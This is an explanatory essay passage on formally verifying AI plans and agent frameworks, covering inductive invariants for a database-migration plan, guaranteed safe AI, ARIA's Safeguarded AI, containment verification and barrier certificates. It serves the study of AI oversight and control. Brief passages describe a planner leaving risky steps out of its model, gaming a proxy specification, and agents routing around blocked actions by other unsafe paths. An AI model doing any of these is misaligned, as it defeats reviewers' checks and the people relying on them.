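The choice of examples matters because a typical run may look fine under a bad specification. Hurley and colleagues propose that software should look for runs that only just satisfy the specification. Signal temporal logic, the language in both of their teams' experiments, makes this possible because it can measure how close a run comes to breaking a rule. If the rule is to stay at least two metres from people, the software could show a robot passing at exactly two metres, and a person could decide whether that was acceptable.

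Training might also help, and both teams suggest learning from professions that look for ways around rules, such as auditing and law. One participant in the 2024 study did something similar by imagining that the robot was trying to get caught and checking whether the specification allowed it. After ruling that out, the participant checked whether the robot could fail to reach the goal in time.

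## Whether reviewers of AI plans could be given the right invariant

In some proposals for safe AI, one system makes a plan, and other systems and people judge it and can reject it before it is carried out. Drexler, in *The Open Agency Model*, prefers such arrangements, called open agencies, to a single opaque agent. In an open agency, AI systems plan and carry out the work under human guidance. Specifying a task, solving it and checking the solution are separate jobs.

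David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad, proposed a more ambitious version. According to a summary quoted in *Gaia Network*, developers would use AI systems close to human-level generality to build a detailed simulation of the world. They would then train an AI inside the simulation and formally verify there that it respects broad human preferences and avoids catastrophes. In a 2024 note added to *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, davidad called that draft largely outdated and pointed readers to Safeguarded AI, a programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA).

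Any such design must give the reviewers something to check, so it could require the planner to supply an inductive invariant along with the plan.

### A plan to move a database

Suppose an AI agent has to move a company's database to a new server and delete the old copies. Applications keep writing new data during the move. A copy is *current* if it contains every write so far and *stale* otherwise. The property to prove is that at least one copy is always current.

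At the start there is one copy, which is current. The transition model allows four kinds of step:

- **Copy:** the agent makes a new copy of the database.
- **Verify:** the agent compares a copy with the latest data and, if the copy is current, marks it as verified.
- **Write:** an application adds new data to one current copy, which makes all the others stale.
- **Delete:** the agent deletes a copy, but only if another copy has a mark.

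The agent plans to copy the database, verify the new copy and delete the original. A reviewer who traces these steps will find nothing wrong, but the property fails the preservation check. In the counterexample, copy A is current and copy B is stale but marked. The rule lets the agent delete A because B is marked, which leaves no current copy.

The obvious clause to add, "every marked copy is current", lets deletion pass the check but fails at writes. Deletion passes because the marked copy that permits it must be current and remains afterwards. But if A and B are both current and B has a mark, a write to A makes B stale, and B keeps its mark.

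The agent can reach this counterexample's starting state by copying A to B and verifying B. If a write to A comes next and the agent then deletes A, the newest data is lost. This fault is real, so the system must change so that every write also clears all the marks.

With that change, the two clauses together pass the preservation check.

| Step | At least one copy is current | Every marked copy is current |
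|---|---|---|
| Copy | Existing copies stay as they were | The new copy has no mark |
| Verify | No data changes | The agent marks only a current copy |
| Write | The copy that receives the data stays current | No marks remain |
| Delete | The other copy has a mark, so it is current | No remaining copy changes |

The invariant holds in the initial state because the only copy is current and has no mark. It implies the property because its first clause is the property itself. The second clause is inductive on its own, so a reviewer can approve it first and then rely on it when checking the first clause.

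The proof covers any number of copies, writes and deletions in any order. The guarantee holds even if the agent abandons its plan halfway through, as long as every step is one of these four kinds.

It does not cover a disk error that damages a copy after verification, because the model has no such step. If we add one, both clauses fail. Damage can make a marked copy stale without clearing its mark, and can destroy the only current copy. Requiring two other marked copies before a deletion would not solve the problem, since just after a write only one copy has the newest data. The company would have to send each write to several copies at once and assume a limit on how many can fail.

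The model also treats a deletion as one indivisible step. Real software might check for a mark first and delete a moment later. Suppose it finds a mark on B, but before it deletes A, a write to A makes B stale and clears the mark. The software then deletes A anyway. A solver would find this fault if the model split deletion into two steps, but someone has to realise that the split is needed.

### Dividing the work

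The database plan suggests a way to divide the work between the planner, a machine and people.

| Job | Who does it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Propose the plan and the invariant | The planner | "Every marked copy is current" |
| Check initiation, preservation and sufficiency | A solver or proof checker | Does a write leave a mark on a stale copy? |
| Judge the property | People | Is one current copy enough? |
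| Judge the transition model | People, helped by tests | Can a copy decay? Can a write interrupt a deletion? |

Machine checks catch a wrong invariant, but reviewers need to examine the property and the transition model carefully if the planner also wrote either of them. A planner could make its proof easier by leaving a step that could violate the property out of the model.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar division for AI systems in general. In this approach, a *world model* describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world, a *safety specification* states which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* produces a proof or a bound on the probability of a violation. An inductive invariant is one way to build such a proof. The verifier can check the AI's output instead of the AI itself, so the guarantee doesn't depend on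 anyone understanding how the AI works.

Dalrymple and colleagues want people to deliberate and decide together which risks the specification should allow. They argue that writing down specifications and assumptions makes public oversight easier, because regulators and other outsiders can then challenge them.

The ARIA programme set out in early 2024 to demonstrate this approach and to build agreement that powerful AI should act only through verified "gatekeepers". In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) explained that davidad, then the programme's director, had dropped plans for a team to develop specialised AI for the work because general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. The £18 million set aside for that team went to tools for modelling and proof.

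Nora Ammann has since succeeded davidad as director. The programme's revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, describes timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely than before and focuses on making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the programme has £59 million. ARIA cancelled a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems. A later call, open until July 2026, sought teams to verify or attack security-critical components.

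Software is a relatively good place to start, because its code already defines much of what it can do. It also has a precedent in HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA. The programme's verified components withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, including a crewed helicopter.

The revised thesis still divides the work in much the same way. Ammann expects that as AI does more of the modelling and proving, trust will depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people must audit carefully. The programme is funding tools to help them do this by pointing out edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions.

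### A proof that allows any action

Engineers can verify the software through which an agent acts instead of checking each plan. In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) do this for PocketFlow, a small *agent framework*, which is ordinary software that turns a language model's output into actions, such as reading a file or calling a tool.

The proof assumes nothing about how the language model chooses its actions. In Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier, the model appears as a procedure with no code inside, so the verifier has to allow for any action of the four permitted kinds. The preservation check therefore applies even if the model is malicious or confused.

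PocketFlow lets the agent read files only inside a chosen folder, call only tools on an approved list, and take at most a fixed number of steps. The verified model records the agent's reads and tool calls in a history variable. The invariants are that every recorded file is in the folder, every recorded tool is on the list, and the step count is within the limit.

The proof connects two transition models. One is an abstract specification of a safe framework, and the other describes in detail how PocketFlow works. Dafny checks four things:

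1. The specification obeys the rules at every step, whichever actions the AI chooses.
2. The initial states of the two models match.
3. For every step PocketFlow can take from a matching state, the specification allows a step with the same action and a corresponding external effect, and the resulting states match too.
4. If the specification's step obeys the rules, so does PocketFlow's.

By induction, every run of the detailed model matches a run of the specification, so PocketFlow obeys the rules throughout. Dafny then compiles the verified code into Python.

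The main assumption is that the agent has no other way to affect the outside world. If it can also open a network connection directly, or exploit a bug in Python, the proof doesn't cover what it does that way. Moon and Varshney also have to trust Dafny, its compiler and the code that converts the language model's output into an action. Their formal model leaves out concurrency, timing and hardware faults. They recommend running the framework inside a sandbox, which limits the damage from anything that bypasses the framework.

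The guarantee also weakens as the listed actions become broader. If an approved tool can run any command on the computer, the proof shows only that the agent used an approved tool.

A framework like this could protect the database by giving the agent a delete action that works only if another copy is marked. Reviewers would then check the framework once, instead of checking every plan the agent makes. But the applications write to the database without going through the agent's framework, so the database itself would still have to clear the marks.

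### Barrier certificates for continuous motion

A robot or a power grid changes continuously, so there may be no single next state to check. A *barrier certificate* replaces the invariant with a function B that assigns a number to each state. In one common form, it has to meet three conditions:

- B is at least 0 in every initial state.
- B is negative in every unsafe state.
- Wherever B is exactly 0, the system's motion makes B increase.

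The first condition is initiation and the second gives sufficiency. The third gives preservation without anyone having to calculate the system's path, because the system would have to cross B = 0 to leave the safe region, and its motion there always pushes it back.

In *LLM2Cert*, Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) use a language model to propose these functions, and solvers and the proof assistant Lean to check them. One of their examples is a system with two variables, x and y, that starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 centred on (2, 2). The language model proposed a controller and the function B = 1 − x² − y², which makes the safe region a disc of radius 1 around the origin. All the initial states are inside this safe disc, and all the unsafe states are outside it, since the nearest is about 1.83 from the origin.

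The remaining condition concerns the edge of the disc, where x² + y² = 1. The rate at which B changes is:

2x²/(1 + x²) + 2y²/(1 + y²) + (x²/5 − 7/5)xy + (2/5)(1 + cos x)y²

On the edge, the first two terms sum to at least 1, the third is never below −0.7, and the last is never negative. B therefore increases there at a rate of at least 0.3, so the system cannot leave the disc. The one solver able to handle this condition ran out of time, but a language-model agent proved it in Lean on the third attempt.

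The tool produced fully verified certificates for 81 of 105 problems, or 77%. When the language model made only one proposal and received no feedback, the figure was 60%.

Some much larger systems are easier to certify because they are *monotone*, which means that raising one variable never lowers any variable at the next step. In a monotone traffic model, for example, adding cars to one road never reduces the number on another a moment later. In *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*, Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) trained neural networks to act as barrier certificates for monotone systems with up to 13,659 variables. If any state worse than an unsafe one is also unsafe, checking the worst cases in a finite number of regions is enough. The method learns how the system behaves from a simulator, so the certificate is only as reliable as the simulator.

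All these proofs concern software around an AI or systems with well-defined dynamics. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) concludes that current methods cannot give strong assurance about how frontier AI systems behave. Its steering committee included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI proposal.

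### Can anyone model an open-ended setting?

Four kinds of step may be enough for the database, but a plan to run a company would also have to account for customers, competitors, employees and the law. Dalrymple and colleagues give several replies to the objection that the world is too complex to model adequately.

Every approach to safety depends on beliefs about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. But explicit assumptions can still be too inaccurate for a proof that relies on them to be worth much.

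Another argument is that an AI can carry out dangerous, complicated plans reliably only if it can predict the world well, so accurate models must be possible. But a planner needs to predict only what happens along its route, while a safety proof has to cover everything that might go wrong. The planner's knowledge may also be inside a neural network that nobody can read.

A world model can also allow for its own errors, but these add up over a long plan, just as a judge's misses do. For us to be 95% sure that a plan proved safe for 1,000 steps is really safe, the model's chance of error at each step must be no more than about 0.005%. It is hard to see how anyone could show that a model of human behaviour has an error rate that low.

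Dalrymple and colleagues' most promising reply is that the model can list what people might do without predicting what they will do. The database model, for example, lets an application write at any moment. An invariant then has to hold in every case, so the probabilities don't matter. Deciding what to include is difficult. If the model leaves out a real possibility, the proof may be worthless, but if it allows too much, no plan can pass. For example, if the model allows every copy to decay at any moment, the agent cannot guarantee that a current copy survives.

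It is easy to leave other agents out of the model used to check a plan. In a comment on *The Open Agency Model*, a reader warns that a system can drift in a harmful direction even if every part of it is well behaved. Suppose two agents manage the same two copies of a database, A and B, and each keeps a private list of the copies it has verified. The first agent verifies B and deletes A, while the second, which verified A earlier, deletes B. Each plan is safe in a model where no other agent deletes anything, but together they destroy the database. A model that includes both agents would reveal the problem.

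Since some omissions are likely, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitoring the system while it runs. If events stop matching the model, a simpler backup controller takes over and brings the system to a safe state. For the database, the backup could stop all deletions. A backup for a self-driving car is harder to design, because switching off the car's controller in traffic would be dangerous. In either case, monitoring helps only if the mismatch shows up before the damage is done.

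### Properties that resist definition

Unlike "at least one copy is current", "people stay in charge" has no clear meaning. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss the same difficulty with "harm", which has disputed borderline cases and may depend on many facts about the world. Among other things, they suggest using a narrower condition that is easier to state and strict enough to ensure safety.

For "people stay in charge", a designer might start with two conditions:

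- An authorised person can stop the plan before any irreversible step.
- No step of the plan changes who is authorised.

A solver can check both. But both may be true while the authorised person approves hundreds of requests an hour, or relies on a misleading summary that the planner wrote. The proof would show that two important powers are preserved, but not that people are really in charge.

Dalrymple and colleagues warn that a measurable substitute for what people want may match it in ordinary cases but stop matching once a system optimises for the substitute. A planner that searches thousands of plans for one that passes the checks may find a case where the two differ.

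It sometimes helps to define safety for the whole system instead of its parts. It is hard to state exactly when a car's vision software has recognised a pedestrian correctly, but much easier to define a collision. But nobody has found an equally clear whole-system definition of "people stay in charge".

Even when a rule is clear in ordinary language, a language model may translate it badly into a formal language. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify, verify and enforce safe behaviour by language-model agents. On one benchmark, between 24.8% and 34.2% of translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. The search for studies ended in May 2026, so newer models may do better.

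### Do reviewers need to read the invariant?

The 2016 proof of Raft needed 90 invariants, and an AI's plan could need many more. Few reviewers would understand them all. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that people need not understand the proof, only the program that checks it, which can be a few hundred lines long.

The proof uses the invariant only to connect the transition model to the property, and the machine checks that connection. A reviewer could therefore approve the database plan without seeing the clause "every marked copy is current". People still have to judge the property and the transition model, and for a large plan the model may be thousands of lines long.

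A short invariant can still be useful as an explanation. Someone who reads that every marked copy is current may wonder what else could make one stale, and think of disk errors. A list of ninety clauses is less likely to prompt such questions. Researchers have found that people often misjudge formal specifications, but their experiments did not test whether an invariant helps people find mistakes in a transition model. A planner could give the machine the full invariant and give people a short account of the main clauses, though that account would need checking too.

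### Safe plans that never finish

The corrected database plan could run forever without achieving anything. Suppose applications write new data every second and the agent needs a minute between verifying a copy and deleting another. Every write clears the marks, so the agent never deletes anything, even though the safety property holds throughout.

In this case, the designer can loosen the rule without giving up the proof. A write could update every marked copy in the same step instead of clearing the marks. The marked copies were current before the write, so they remain current, and both clauses still pass. But each write then has to reach several servers at once.

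Agents blocked by a safety rule do not always find a safe alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe a study in which a system blocked 94% of unsafe actions by agents handling transactions. In most settings, the agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This is only one study, and it tested blocking actions during a task. If a checker instead examines the whole plan in advance, the planner can use any counterexamples to revise it before doing anything irreversible. But Dantas and colleagues found no system that gives formal guarantees for whole tasks performed by language-model agents.

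### A theorem that claims too much

*Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) argues that no fixed verifier can certify all safe behaviour, however much computing power it has. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of a piece of data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. Hasan treats each AI decision, together with its input and the policy it must follow, as a single piece of data.

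The theorem is that, for a large enough number n, a sound proof system cannot prove that any particular decision is both compliant and more complex than n. If it could, a short program could search through all the proofs until it found one like this, then print the decision. That program would be a description of the decision shorter than n, which the proof rules out.

Hasan's conclusion that some compliant decisions must be impossible to certify does not follow from the theorem, which limits proofs that a decision is both compliant and complex. A safety check only has to prove that the decision is compliant. Suppose a policy forbids payments above 100. A payment of 50 with a million random characters in its reference field is extremely complex, but a checker only has to read the amount to verify compliance.

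Hasan recommends attaching a separate proof to each decision instead of relying on a universal verifier. The proposal to supply an invariant with each plan already does something similar. This theorem does not add to the existing limits on finding and checking invariants.

### What the property leaves out

The agent could satisfy "at least one copy is current" by putting the only current copy on a public server, or by encrypting it with a key that nobody has. The proof would be correct in both cases. Adding clauses about access and confidentiality would fix these two problems, but no check can confirm that the list of clauses is complete.

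A property can also leave something out because of how someone encoded it. Moon and Varshney used language models to write formal specifications from a template. One of their test agents searched documents, but the template had no field for this. In one version of the experiment, the language model left the nearest field empty. The rule that every entry in that field must be permitted was then true because there were no entries, even though nothing monitored the searches. The specification passed all three of their automatic quality tests. They recommend also testing that each such field can contain an entry.

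AI systems may also help people notice what a property omits. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest using them to criticise specifications and to find cases where two candidate specifications give different answers. For the database, one candidate might require a current copy, and another a current copy on the company's own servers. An AI could then show the reviewer a plan that leaves the only current copy on a public server, which the first allows and the second forbids. The reviewer could choose between the candidates without reading either formula.
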